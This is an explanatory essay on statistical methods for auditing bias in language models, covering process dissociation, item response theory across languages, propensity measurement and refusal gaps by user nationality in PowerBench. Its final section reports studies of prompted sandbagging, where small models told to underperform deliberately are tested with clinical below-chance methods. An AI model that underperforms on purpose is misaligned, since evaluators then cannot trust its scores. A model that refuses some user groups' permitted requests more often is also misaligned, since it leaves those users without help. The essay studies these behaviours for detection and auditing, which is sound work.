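Keith Payne applied the method to race in 2001, after New York police officers killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man whose wallet they had mistaken for a gun. In Payne's weapon task, a Black or White man's face flashes on a screen, followed by a gun or a hand tool, and the participant has to identify the object. The evidence agrees with the stereotype that links Black men to guns when a gun follows a Black face, and conflicts with it when a tool does.

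Participants mistook tools for guns more often after seeing Black faces. Payne explains in *What Mistakes Disclose* (2008) that the race of the face changed the estimated pull of the stereotype but not how well participants told guns from tools. Making participants answer faster sharply reduced their use of the evidence but left the pull unchanged.

Later studies have mostly supported this. Lundberg, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, tested 182 students and found that race affected only the stereotype's pull, whether the men in the photographs looked about 28 or about 68. But Rivera-Rodriguez, Sherwood and colleagues (2021), in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat*, found that the race of the face affected neither speed nor accuracy.

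### From two rates to two estimates

Let C be the probability that the evidence settles the answer, and let A be the probability of giving the stereotyped answer when it doesn't. C is not the criterion c of signal detection theory, which is calculated from the same two rates but under different assumptions.

If the evidence agrees with the stereotype, there are two ways to reach the stereotyped answer. Either the evidence leads there, or the evidence fails and the stereotype leads there:

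P(stereotyped answer | agree) = C + A(1 − C)

If they conflict, only the second route remains:

P(stereotyped answer | conflict) = A(1 − C)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives C. Dividing the conflict rate by 1 − C then gives A. Here are three invented models that read short texts and answer questions like the one about the server, choosing between a man and a woman:

| | Stereotyped answer when evidence agrees | Stereotyped answer when evidence conflicts | C | A |
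|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 15% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model 3 | 85% | 25% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

If a test has equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting questions, A is the share of errors that follow the stereotype. On 100 questions of each kind, Model 1 makes 15 errors that follow the stereotype and 5 that go against it, so A is 15/20. Model 2 uses the evidence equally well, but its errors are split evenly between the two directions, so it shows no pull.

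Model 3 gives the most wrong stereotyped answers, even though the stereotype has a weaker pull on it than on Model 1. Its bigger problem is that it uses the evidence less. A developer who counted only stereotyped errors might work on removing the stereotype when improving how the model reads the evidence would help more.

Payne describes a similar case in people. Participants who expected to discuss their answers with others made more stereotyped errors in the weapon task. Their automatic bias (A) had not changed, but they had lost some control over their answers, especially if the coming discussion made them anxious.

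C measures performance, which can fall short of competence. Having to answer within half a second lowers a person's C, even though the person still knows the difference between a wrench and a gun. Likewise, a low C in a language model may mean that the model can't understand the text, or that it can but didn't in this test.

### Are the two influences independent?

The equations assume that the pull (A) is unrelated to whether the evidence succeeds (C). Suppose that C is 0.9 and A is 0.5 on half the questions, and C is 0.5 and A is 0.9 on the other half, so both average 0.70. The model then gives the stereotyped answer 95 percent of the time when the evidence agrees with it and 25 percent when the evidence conflicts. From these rates, the equations give a C of 0.70 but an A of 0.83. That figure is correct for cases where the evidence fails, but it overstates the average pull across all questions,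 because most failures come from questions with a strong pull.

Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman raised this objection in memory research after finding that the two estimates were correlated. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout replied that averaging over people or items can create such correlations even when the processes are independent on each trial. Auditors of language models can avoid some of this averaging by asking both versions of one question hundreds of times and estimating C and A for that question. If a model always gives the same answer, though, auditors must average over questions.

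### Which influence acts first?

The stereotype might supply a default answer that the evidence sometimes overrides. On agreeing questions, the answer is then correct either because the default is right, with probability A, or because the evidence corrects a wrong default, with probability (1 − A)C. The total, A + (1 − A)C, equals C + A(1 − C), the probability if the evidence comes first, so answers alone can't show which comes first. *Extensions of multinomial processing tree models for continuous variables* (Gutkin and Heck, 2025) explains that separating these accounts requires response times. *Cognitive processes underlying the weapon identification task* (Laukenmann, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2023) used response times from eight data sets and concluded that the stereotype interferes from the start of each trial. Language models have no comparable response times, so this evidence isn't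 available for them.

The stereotype might also capture the answer, so that the evidence has no effect. Jacoby and Stephen Lindsay found that this fits the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word like "red" printed in blue. If S is the probability of capture, accuracy is S + (1 − S)C when evidence and stereotype agree and (1 − S)C when they conflict, so S is the difference between the two accuracies. Models 1 and 3 then have the same pull, because each is 10 points less accurate on conflicting questions (95 against 85 percent, and 85 against 75). Payne reports that results from the weapon task consistently favor the original equations over capture. It is still unknown whether this is also true of language models.

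### What guessing does to A

A also includes any preference for one answer over the other that is unrelated to the stereotype. *The Influence of Race on Weapon Identification* (Laukenmann, 2023) describes an experiment that varied how often guns appeared. When 70 percent of the objects were guns, A was 0.77 after Black faces and 0.72 after White faces. When 30 percent were guns, it was 0.22 and 0.18. Changing the share of guns shifted A by more than half the scale, while changing the race of the face shifted it by about 0.04. The stereotype's effect is therefore the difference in A between Black and White faces, not the distance of A from 0.50.

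A language model may prefer the first option listed or the person the text mentions last. An auditor should balance the order of both and also swap the people, so that the same sentence appears once with the woman repairing the server and once with the man.

The estimate of A is also distorted if one answer is easier to recognize than the other. Participants in that experiment recognized guns better than tools. If C is 0.30 for guns and 0.20 for tools, a true A of 0.50 comes out as 0.53 when the calculation assumes a single C.

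The stereotype can also change how people use the evidence. In a second experiment, some participants were told to use race when identifying the object. After Black faces, their C was 0.40 for guns and 0.24 for tools, but after White faces it was 0.28 and 0.31. In this case, C contains part of the stereotype's influence, so comparing A alone would miss that part. Auditors should watch for this when a system prompt tells a model to take the user's background into account.

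### Trees with more branches

Psychologists have responded to these disputes with processing-tree models, which represent every route to an answer as a branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that route. When several branches end in the same answer, adding their probabilities gives the predicted rate of that answer. Process dissociation is a small tree with two probabilities. Researchers can build larger trees and check which fits the data best.

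The best-known extension for stereotypes is the Quad model, which Frederica Conrey and colleagues published in 2005. It has four probabilities: that the stereotype becomes active, that the person recognizes the correct answer, that the person overcomes the stereotype when the two conflict, and that a guess goes one way rather than the other when neither the stereotype nor the correct answer is available. Unlike A, the model separates guessing from the stereotype.

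The extra detail requires extra data. With guesses split evenly, Model 1's rates of 95 and 15 percent fit both of these accounts exactly:

| | Stereotype becomes active | Correct answer recognized | Stereotype overcome in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often active, always overcome | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Rarely active, never overcome | 10% | 89% | 0% |

An auditor could decide between them by using neutral questions, where no stereotype favors either answer. If the model recognizes the correct answer 80 percent of the time and guesses on the rest, it will get 90 percent of neutral questions right. If it recognizes the correct answer 89 percent of the time, it will get about 94 percent right. To measure such a small difference reliably, the auditor would need around a thousand neutral questions that are as hard as the others.

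### Benchmarks that already contain the conflict

No published study seems to have applied process dissociation to a language model, although BBQ, a bias benchmark that Alicia Parrish and colleagues released in 2022, has the necessary questions. Each is about people in a short text. Some texts contain the answer, which either fits a stereotype or goes against it. Others don't give enough information, and the correct response is to say so.

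That third answer option complicates the equations. Suppose a model gives these answers to the questions that the text settles:

| | Stereotyped person | Other person | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence agrees with stereotype | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Evidence conflicts with stereotype | 10% | 75% | 15% |

Using the stereotyped answers as they stand gives a C of 0.80 and an A of 0.50. Leaving out the "not enough information" replies gives a C of 0.84 and an A of 0.73. The model also gives these replies more often when the evidence contradicts the stereotype. Neither calculation measures this difference, so the replies need a separate branch.

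Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, take this approach with refusals. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into paired categories, for three 2025 models. In one block, a model had to sort words, such as those about careers and family life, into "Male + Career" or "Female + Family". Another block reversed the pairings. They first estimated how often each model gave a usable answer, which was over 98 percent of the time, and then compared the accuracy of those answers between the two blocks.

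Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate with the reversed career pairings and 2.0 points less accurate in a similar test about science. GPT-5's differences were 0.4 and 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Each block had only 80 trials, so Claude's 8.6-point gap amounts to about seven answers.

Cohen and Kincaid suggest that newer training can greatly reduce such interference. But a difference in accuracy combines both influences. In terms of the earlier equations, it equals

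(1 − C)(2A − 1)

Claude's gap of 8.6 points implies that A is 1 if Claude was 100 percent accurate on the stereotyped pairings, but 0.73 if it was 95 percent accurate. GPT-5's result is even harder to interpret, because the gap can never exceed 1 − C. If GPT-5 sorted by the word's meaning 99.5 percent of the time (C = 0.995), even the strongest possible stereotype would produce a gap of only half a point. The stereotype may have weakened in training, or GPT-5 may sort words so accurately that the stereotype rarely affects its answers. Harder questions would help distinguish these explanations, because they would produce more errors.

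BBQ measures stereotypes about people in a text, but the same design could test whether a model serves its users unequally. Suppose people ask about a medicine in AAVE or standard English and say either that they are pharmacists or that they have no medical training, and the model must choose between a technical explanation and a simple one. It gives the simple one to 95 percent of untrained AAVE users and 15 percent of AAVE-speaking pharmacists, and to 90 and 10 percent of their standard English counterparts. C is then 0.80 for both dialects, so the model uses the stated background equally well in each. When it fails to use that information, it leans toward the simple explanation only for AAVE users (0.75, against 0.50 for standard English users), which would point to a learned disposition.

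### What "automatic" means without time pressure

Psychologists call A the automatic estimate. Automatic processes in people are supposed to be fast, effortless and hard to control, but Payne notes that these features don't always occur together. He defines an automatic influence more loosely, as whatever drives behavior when control fails. That definition can apply to a language model, as long as readers don't take it to imply speed or lack of awareness.

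An auditor could try to imitate time pressure by making a model answer immediately in one condition and letting it write out its reasoning in another. This would work like a deadline only if more reasoning raised C and left A unchanged. If a model moved from Model 3's rates to Model 1's as its reasoning got longer, C would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, but A would also rise from 0.63 to 0.75. Wrong stereotyped answers would become less common, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be stereotyped.

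Existing results suggest that reasoning does more than give a model extra time. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, a 2026 study of dialect prejudice, found that the effect of prompting for step-by-step reasoning depended on the model. With one model, it removed the difference between dialects on a question with two possible jobs, because speakers of both were assigned to software engineering. With another, the answers became more stereotyped. Assignments of African American English speakers to janitorial work rose from 3 to 7, and these speakers were rated trustworthy in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 14 of 15 for standard English speakers. This may happen because a stereotype generated early in the reasoning becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its answer.

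*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning lowered bias scores on a word association test, but only for some biases. The test has no equivalent of C because there is no right answer about which group to pair with a word. A lower score therefore can't show whether the pull weakened or the model got better at putting it aside.

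Instructions may be a more useful test of what "automatic" means for a model. *Best laid plans* (2002), a follow-up to Payne's weapon study, found that drawing attention to race increased the stereotype's pull even when the aim was to avoid using race. An auditor can measure A with and without an instruction to ignore gender or dialect. If A stays the same or rises, the instruction has not reduced the tendency, and a fairness reminder in the system prompt is unlikely to fix it.

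### The same stereotypes in four formats

All these estimates may depend on the style of the test. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) converted 200 statements about stereotypes into four styles of test, including one modeled on BBQ, and gave them to eight models. In 9 of the 28 pairs of models, the model that looked more biased in one style looked less biased in another. Some of those models were nearly tied, but five of the nine reversals were larger than chance would explain.

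Smaller changes, such as rewording a prompt, can also affect a model's answers. When Gan and colleagues asked whether a model agreed with a statement in three equivalent wordings, 10.5 percent of the answers changed at least once. When they repeated the identical question three times, 6.3 percent did. The wording might therefore account for over a third of the changes in the first test, and ordinary randomness for the rest.

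They also required each model to explain its choice. In 31.2 percent of responses, the model chose the stereotyped option but its explanation did not endorse the stereotype. The reverse happened in only 3.0 percent. A forced choice can therefore make a model seem to endorse a stereotype that it does not endorse in its explanation. A comes entirely from forced choices, which is a reason to be careful with it and to check whether the model also gives the stereotyped answer in open replies.

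Varying the format and wording of questions improves a bias estimate more than collecting more responses does. With 200 responses per model, a test that used a single wording missed the model's average bias score across all formats by 10.6 points. Spreading the same number of responses randomly across formats and wordings reduced the error to 1.9 points. An auditor using process dissociation should vary the format in the same way but still match every agreeing question with a conflicting one. Otherwise, a difference in wording could be mistaken for a difference in C or A.

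## Does the gap remain when ability is held equal?

A model that is weaker in Swahili overall will do worse on almost any set of Swahili questions, so a low score on Swahili dosing questions doesn't show that the model treats them differently from other Swahili questions. School examiners face the same problem when girls miss a maths question more often than boys do. The girls who took the test may know less maths, or the question may depend on something other than maths, such as the rules of baseball.

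To decide between these explanations, examiners compare girls and boys who do equally well on the test as a whole. If the question is still harder for one group, it shows differential item functioning, or DIF.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory puts test-takers and questions on the same scale. Its simplest version, the one-parameter model, is the Rasch model from the comparison of 79 models' general and cultural knowledge:

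P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

When ability (θ) equals difficulty (b), the chance of a correct answer is 0.50. It rises to 0.73 when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 0.88 at two units above. Longer versions of the formula add a parameter for how sharply a question separates strong from weak test-takers, and another for lucky guesses.

A question with differential item functioning (DIF) has a different difficulty, b, for each group. Suppose two students both have an ability of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 0 for one student's group and 1 for the other's. Their chances of answering correctly are 0.50 and 0.27. If both students instead have an ability of 2, their chances are 0.88 and 0.73.

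Nobody can observe ability (θ) or difficulty (b) directly, so statisticians estimate both from a table of right and wrong answers. The predictions depend only on the difference between them, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. Estimates from two separately tested groups therefore have no common zero. To put them on the same scale, researchers need anchors, which are questions they assume are equally hard for both groups.

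Another approach is to sort students into bands by ability and compare the groups within each band. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (Maeda and Lu, 2025) describes how this works in American state exams. Examiners divide one group's odds of a correct answer by the other's, pool this ratio across ten bands, and multiply its natural logarithm by −2.35. In the example above, the odds are 1 for one group and 0.37 for the other, so the ratio is 2.7 and the score is −2.35. Examiners usually treat a score beyond ±1 as intermediate DIF and one beyond ±1.5 as large, if it is also statistically reliable.

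DIF is rare in these exams. Among about 42,000 English and maths questions, 2.7 percent favored boys and 3.3 percent favored girls by at least 1 on this scale. The question writers had followed fairness guidelines, so this is roughly the DIF that remains after people have tried to avoid bias.

A question with clear DIF may still be fair. If girls do better at geometry than boys with the same total score, geometry questions will show DIF, even though the exam is supposed to cover geometry. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from a question's wording, and found that many of the words linked to DIF reflected small topics that belonged in the exam. They suggest that this is why human reviewers often can't say what is wrong with a flagged question.

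### One test in eleven languages

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied the method with about 100 open language models, all under 20 billion parameters, as the test-takers. The models answered 250 school maths problems in 11 languages and 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated set of exam questions, in seven languages. The groups compared are languages rather than kinds of people, and the same models took every version.

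The researchers could not assume that a model is equally able in English and Swahili, so their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages. If the anchors are on average 0.8 units harder in Swahili than in English, and another question is 2.0 units harder, then 0.8 of those units come from using Swahili in general and the remaining 1.2 are specific to that question.

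| | Maths problems | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with significant DIF relative to English | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift, in units of b | 1.14 | 1.50 |

On the scale that schools use, the average shifts would be about 2.7 and 3.5, well past the threshold for large DIF. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, the shift changes that chance by about 22 percentage points on average and by about 38 on the flagged questions. On Global MMLU, Swahili had the highest rate (69.1 percent) and Spanish the lowest (21.0 percent).

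The percentages probably overstate how common DIF is in the full tests. Dhar and colleagues tested only the questions left after setting aside the most stable ones as anchors. For the maths problems, 48.3 percent of the 187 tested questions is about 90, or 36 percent of all 250. The 100 models also may not be independent test-takers, if many are variants of the same few base models.

Guessing could also create some false DIF on Global MMLU, just as it could create a false advantage for local languages. If a language makes every question harder by the same amount, guessing will make the difficult questions seem to have shifted less than the easy ones.

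Still, shifts this large make it risky to treat a total score as a measure of ability in a language. Two models with the same Swahili score may have lost points on different questions, for reasons specific to those questions.

### Why DIF can't identify a disposition

A flagged question may have a bad translation. If "at least 12" in an English maths problem becomes "12" in the Swahili version, models will get the Swahili version wrong however able and willing they are. Dhar and colleagues recommend retranslating or removing individual questions, which makes sense for a benchmark. An auditor should have native speakers check the flagged questions before looking for a cause in the model.

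A disposition can cause DIF if it affects only some topics. If training taught a model to deflect medical questions in Swahili, those questions would be harder in Swahili than expected from the model's results on the anchor questions, but arithmetic questions would not be. The same pattern would appear if the model lacked Swahili medical vocabulary. An auditor could therefore use DIF to find which topics to investigate, but would need other tests to establish the cause.

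A disposition that affects every question equally is worse, because DIF analysis can't detect it at all. Suppose a model puts less effort into everything it answers in Swahili, which makes each question one unit harder. Then

σ(θ − (b + 1)) = σ((θ − 1) − b)

The left side describes a model with full ability facing harder questions, and the right side describes a less able model facing the original questions. Both predict the same answers, so no amount of test data can distinguish them. Anchor items don't help, because the disposition lowers the model's results on them too. The analysis would report a lower θ in Swahili and no DIF.

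Matched-pair audits avoid this problem because an auditor can assign the model the same θ for both users and attribute the whole difference to the user. Claude 3 Opus scores 94.1 percent on science questions for the educated American and 69.3 percent for the less educated Iranian, a drop of about 2.0 units on this scale. On questions about common misconceptions, its score drops from 76.5 to 66.2 percent, or 0.5 units.

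A standard DIF analysis of those results could be badly misleading. It would estimate Claude's ability separately for each user, and if it used all the questions as anchors, the estimate would be about 1.2 units lower when the Iranian user asks. The science questions would then look about 0.7 units too hard when he asks, and the misconception questions about 0.7 units too easy. Half the test would seem biased in his favor, even though he got worse answers on both halves.

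### Tendencies with an ideal range

In the one-parameter model, more ability never makes a correct answer less likely. But an assistant can have too much or too little of a tendency such as caution. If asked about a dose for a child, an assistant with too little caution gives one without asking the child's weight, and an assistant with too much never gives one.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend item response theory to such tendencies, which they call propensities. Each question has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and a model is likely to succeed if its propensity θ lies between them:

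P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ))

The first σ is low when the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is low when it has too much. The parameter a sets how steeply the chance of success falls at the limits, and it is larger for narrow ranges. The factor A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the range. With limits of −1 and 1 and the researchers' standard settings, the chance of success is 100 percent at θ = 0, about 57 percent at θ = 1 and 7 percent at θ = 2. If the upper limit moves to infinity, the second σ becomes 1 and only a minimum remains, as with ability.

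The range is wider when more is at stake. Suppose a model has to pick the pot with more money but prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly.

This model could help an auditor because too much caution and too little ability should cause different failures. Suppose an audit includes some questions that a model should answer with a dose, with limits of −3 and 1 for caution, and others where it should send the parent to a doctor, with limits of −1 and 3. The formula gives these success rates:

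| Model's caution | Should give a dose | Should send to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 0, with English-speaking parents | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5, with Swahili-speaking parents | 33% | 98% |

A general loss of ability would probably lower accuracy both on questions that need a doctor and on questions that don't. But a model that doesn't understand Swahili medical questions might recommend a doctor every time, and it would then do badly on the questions that don't need one and perfectly on those that do. The auditor would still have to check comprehension separately, for example by asking the model to restate the questions in English.

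Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated four propensities: preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge). They wrote about 250 easy questions for each, so that lack of ability would rarely affect the results, and had GPT-4.1 set the limits for each question from a written rubric. A model's θ is the value that makes its pattern of successes and failures most probable. Unlike ordinary item response theory, this method doesn't require a large group of other test-takers.

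To check the estimates, they used system prompts to push twelve models toward one extreme or the other of a propensity in seven steps. The measured propensity usually followed the prompts closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and propensity. Exceptions included the model Nemo, whose measured introversion barely followed the prompts (a correlation of 0.12).

They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. They compared a classifier's predictions from ratings of the abilities each question requires with its predictions from those ratings plus the limits for propensities. The classifier was scored by the chance that it ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text provided, adding ultracrepidarianism raised this chance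 from 0.673 to 0.689 for models with a neutral prompt.

On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensities raised the classifier's score by 0.019 when it had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen, with improvements for 10 of 12 models. When it had already seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. So propensities add some information beyond ability ratings, but not much on ordinary tests. They might matter more in an audit of user groups, where the questions can be easy enough that ability is not the main obstacle.

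In October 2026 an overlapping team released *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers many more propensities. It has 8,376 questions on 28 of them, including need for power, agreeableness and conformity. The team hasn't yet used the questions to measure any AI system. Their only check was to have one language model write questions for a particular range and another set the limits for those questions. Both limits matched exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and were within one level for 83.2 percent, on a scale from −3 to +3. Because the questions and the ratings rely on the same rubrics, this tests consistency rather than accuracy.

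None of the 28 scales measures a tendency to treat groups of users differently, but an auditor may not need such a scale. The auditor could ask a model the same questions as two users who differ only in their stated schooling. If the model's estimated ultracrepidarianism is 0.2 for one user and 1.5 for the other, it is more willing to answer the second user without knowing the answer. Small differences are less reliable, since the agreement figures suggest that many of the limits could be off by a whole level.

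### Do better models have smaller gaps?

Comparing a gap across weaker and stronger models seems like a simple way to tell whether it comes from missing ability or a learned disposition. A gap caused by missing ability should shrink as models improve, but one caused by a learned disposition could persist or even grow, because making a model more knowledgeable doesn't necessarily change how it treats people.

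The gap should be measured in log-odds, the units of θ and b, because a gap in percentage points can shrink as a model improves even if the disposition stays the same. Suppose a disposition always makes every question one unit harder for a group. A model that answers other users correctly 50 percent of the time will answer this group correctly 27 percent of the time, a gap of 23 points. For a better model, the rates might be 95 and 88 percent, a gap of only 7 points, although the gap in log-odds is still 1.

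*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) provides data from 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. Most of the requests ask for help in gaining power, taking it from someone, or reducing someone else's. In one, a researcher with a new doctorate wants sole control over the access terms of a national archive. The team varied the user's nationality and the language, and measured each model's general capability by its average accuracy on two sets of difficult exam questions.

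The models were more likely to refuse users from China than users from the United States, with odds of refusal 1.36 to 1.53 times as high depending on the type of request. If the models refused American users 20 percent of the time, odds 1.4 times as high would mean refusing Chinese users about 26 percent of the time. The requests were in English and the user's country appeared only in the system prompt, so a lack of language skill can't explain the difference. The models also don't need different knowledge to answer the two groups, so this is a fairly clear case of a disposition.

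The results for language are less clear. For 20 of the 22 models with usable Swahili, the gap in refusal rates between the most and least refused languages was larger than chance would explain, but those languages varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 11.8 percent of power-related requests in English and 27.6 percent in French, while Grok 4.3 refused 35.1 percent in English and 19.3 percent in Chinese.

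The models' rankings of the languages barely agreed, and the amount of web text in a language had no detectable relation to how often the models refused requests in it. This counts against a simple competence explanation, because if a shortage of training text caused the gaps, most models should have trouble with the same languages. However, a model can refuse less in a language because it fails to detect what makes a request sensitive.

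Capability also seems to have little relation to the size of the language gap. Martorell and colleagues list each model's capability score and how far its language gap exceeds what chance would produce. Across the 22 models, the two correlate at about −0.10, so more capable models tended to have only slightly smaller gaps.

This is weak evidence that the gaps are dispositions. With only 22 models, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.50 to 0.33. The best-fitting line predicts that the most capable model's gap will be 1.6 percentage points smaller than the least capable one's. But the data are compatible with anything from 9 points smaller to 6 points larger, and a 9-point reduction would eliminate the average gap of 7.5 points.

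The choice of models also makes a flat line more likely. Martorell and colleagues excluded the two least capable of the 24 models from the language analysis because their Swahili replies were unusable. These models had refused 86 and 48 percent of Swahili requests, compared with 8 and 18 percent of English ones. The grader counted any reply that failed to engage with the request as a refusal, so incoherent Swahili would have counted. Excluding these models is reasonable in a study of bias, but it removes the cases where a competence gap is most obvious.

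The capability score is also a poor measure of ability in Swahili or Hindi, because both exams are in English. A model could improve at graduate-level science without understanding Swahili any better, which would leave a competence gap in Swahili unchanged. Models that rarely refuse also add noise. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused about 1 percent of power-related requests in every language, so it had almost no room to show a gap.

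One gap did grow with capability, whereas a competence gap should shrink. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusing a power-related request roughly doubled, and this effect grew by a factor of 1.20 for each standard deviation increase in capability. But the trend depended mostly on models whose decisions changed often between the two versions, and it wasn't significant when every model counted equally. Stronger models may also be better at noticing that the user is an agent, in which case capability would make an existing disposition easier to see.

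An auditor could get a more informative slope by plotting the gap against the specific skill instead of general capability. For the Swahili-speaking parents, the auditor would measure how well each model understands Swahili medical questions and check whether models that understand them better also deflect them less. Successive versions of one model would be especially useful if the developer had improved its Swahili without changing its safety training. If comprehension rose but the deflection rate stayed the same, poor comprehension would be an unlikely cause.

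## Can wrong answers reveal that the right one was known?

So far, most of the evidence about what a model knows has come from its right answers, but wrong answers can be evidence too. Someone who knows nothing will get some questions on a multiple-choice test right by chance, so scoring reliably below chance usually requires some idea of which options to avoid.

Clinicians use this reasoning when a patient may be feigning an impairment, for instance to win compensation. In a symptom validity test, a patient who reports severe memory loss might be shown a series of pictures, then shown each one again beside a new picture and asked to pick the familiar one. A patient with no memory of the pictures should get about half of the pairs right, while one who remembers them but keeps choosing the new picture will get fewer.

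Suppose the patient gets 36 of 100 pairs right. If C(100, k) is the number of ways to get exactly k pairs right, the probability that a guesser scores 36 or lower is

P(X ≤ 36) = [C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 36)] / 2^100 ≈ 0.003

Only about 1 guesser in 300 would score this low. A guesser would score 43 or lower about 10% of the time, so a score of 43 would be little evidence that the right answers were known.

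### A normal score clears nobody

Many people who feign don't score below chance. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) report that checking for below-chance scores catches only 40 to 60 percent of people asked to feign in laboratory studies, though it correctly clears about 95 percent of genuine performers. A review of testing after brain injury, *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury*, calls a score significantly below chance the "sine qua non" of malingering, which taken literally would wrongly imply that everyone who feigns scores that low.

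Among real patients, below-chance scores can be rarer still. Erdodi (2023), in *From "below chance" to "a single error is one too many"*, found that none of 470 patients scored below chance on either of two such tests, although some had failed several other validity checks. The tests are so easy that all 40 patients with dementia scored above chance. Erdodi concludes that an above-chance score has "no negative predictive value", meaning it is no evidence of an honest performance.

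How often people score below chance also depends on the test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009), in *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, compared three tests in 1,032 people with claims such as brain injury or chronic pain. Two of the tests produced below-chance scores more often than the third, and sections that seemed harder did so more often than sections that seemed easy.

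A little algebra shows why the method misses so much. Suppose a test-taker knows a share K of the answers, gives a wrong answer to a share w of the questions it knows, and guesses among m options on the rest:

P(correct) = K(1 − w) + (1 − K)/m

The test-taker's expected score falls below the chance rate of 1/m only if w, the share of known questions it answers wrong, is greater than 1 − 1/m, however much it knows. That threshold is 50 percent with two options, 75 percent with four, and 90 percent with ten. A model that gave Swahili-speaking parents wrong answers to 60 percent of the questions it could answer would still score above chance on a four-option test. If it instead ignored some questions and picked an option at random, its expected score could fall to chance but not below it.

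### Missing the easy questions

A performance curve is more sensitive because it uses the difficulty of each question. People normally get fewer questions right as they get harder. Orthey and colleagues describe a 100-question test by Richard Frederick and Hilary Foster on which people who feigned scored below chance on the easy questions and closer to chance on the hard ones.

They also recount a case from Merrill and Cheryl Hiscock, who asked a patient to remember a five-digit number for 5, 10 or 15 seconds and then pick it from two options. The longer waits didn't make the task meaningfully harder, since a five-year-old scored above chance at all three delays. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after 10 and 15, as if responding to how hard the task looked.

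An auditor could draw such a curve for two users by sorting questions according to how often the model answers them correctly for one of them. In this invented example with four-option questions, the model gives the neuroscientist better answers than the fisherman, and the two right-hand columns show what different causes would do to his scores:

| Questions | Neuroscientist | Fisherman, if every question became harder | Fisherman, if the model ignored a third of the questions |
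|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 92% | 74% |
| Medium | 80% | 54% | 62% |
| Hard | 50% | 33% | 42% |

His average is 59 percent in both columns, so the total score can't separate the causes. But a general loss of ability barely affects the easy questions, while ignoring questions costs the most points there. (The first of the two columns makes every question 1.5 units harder on the item response scale, with an allowance for guessing.)

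A flat curve still doesn't prove a learned disposition, because a long biography might distract a model on a random third of the questions. The curve is also less reliable across languages. Dhar and colleagues found that many questions change in difficulty with the language, so a question that is easy in English may be hard in Swahili.

### Three small models with orders to underperform

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether the clinicians' method works on language models. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) each answered 2,000 ten-option questions on physics, law, psychology and economics under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 trials. One instruction was to underperform deliberately.

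Under that instruction, none of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the chance rate of 10 percent. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6 percent in law. Despite the instruction, Qwen and Phi gave the same answer as usual to 61 to 89 percent of questions, depending on the subject.

When told to do badly, Llama shifted its answers toward particular letters. It chose option E for 31.8 percent of questions and F for 26.1 percent. This raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions whose right answer was E.

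The same study shows that below-chance scores are possible. When the prompt asked for the least likely answer, Qwen scored between 2.4 and 5.4 percent in three subjects and 12.0 percent in law, and Phi scored between 3.0 and 8.4 percent. Each of these scores comes from only about 167 questions, so Phi's 8.4 percent could easily be due to chance, but its 3.0 percent could not. Llama still scored above 10 percent. Qwen and Phi therefore had the knowledge to avoid right answers, although the general instruction to underperform didn't reveal it.

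The original options always appeared in the same order, so the test itself might have led Llama to choose E. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) moved every option to a new letter. Llama chose E for 51.2 percent of questions before the move and 49.9 percent after it. Llama was right 72.1 percent of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A.

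Llama's preference for E is clear across the whole test but doesn't determine each answer. Llama kept the same letter on only 37.3 percent of questions, below the 50 percent that Cacioli had set in advance as the standard for a fixed position rule.

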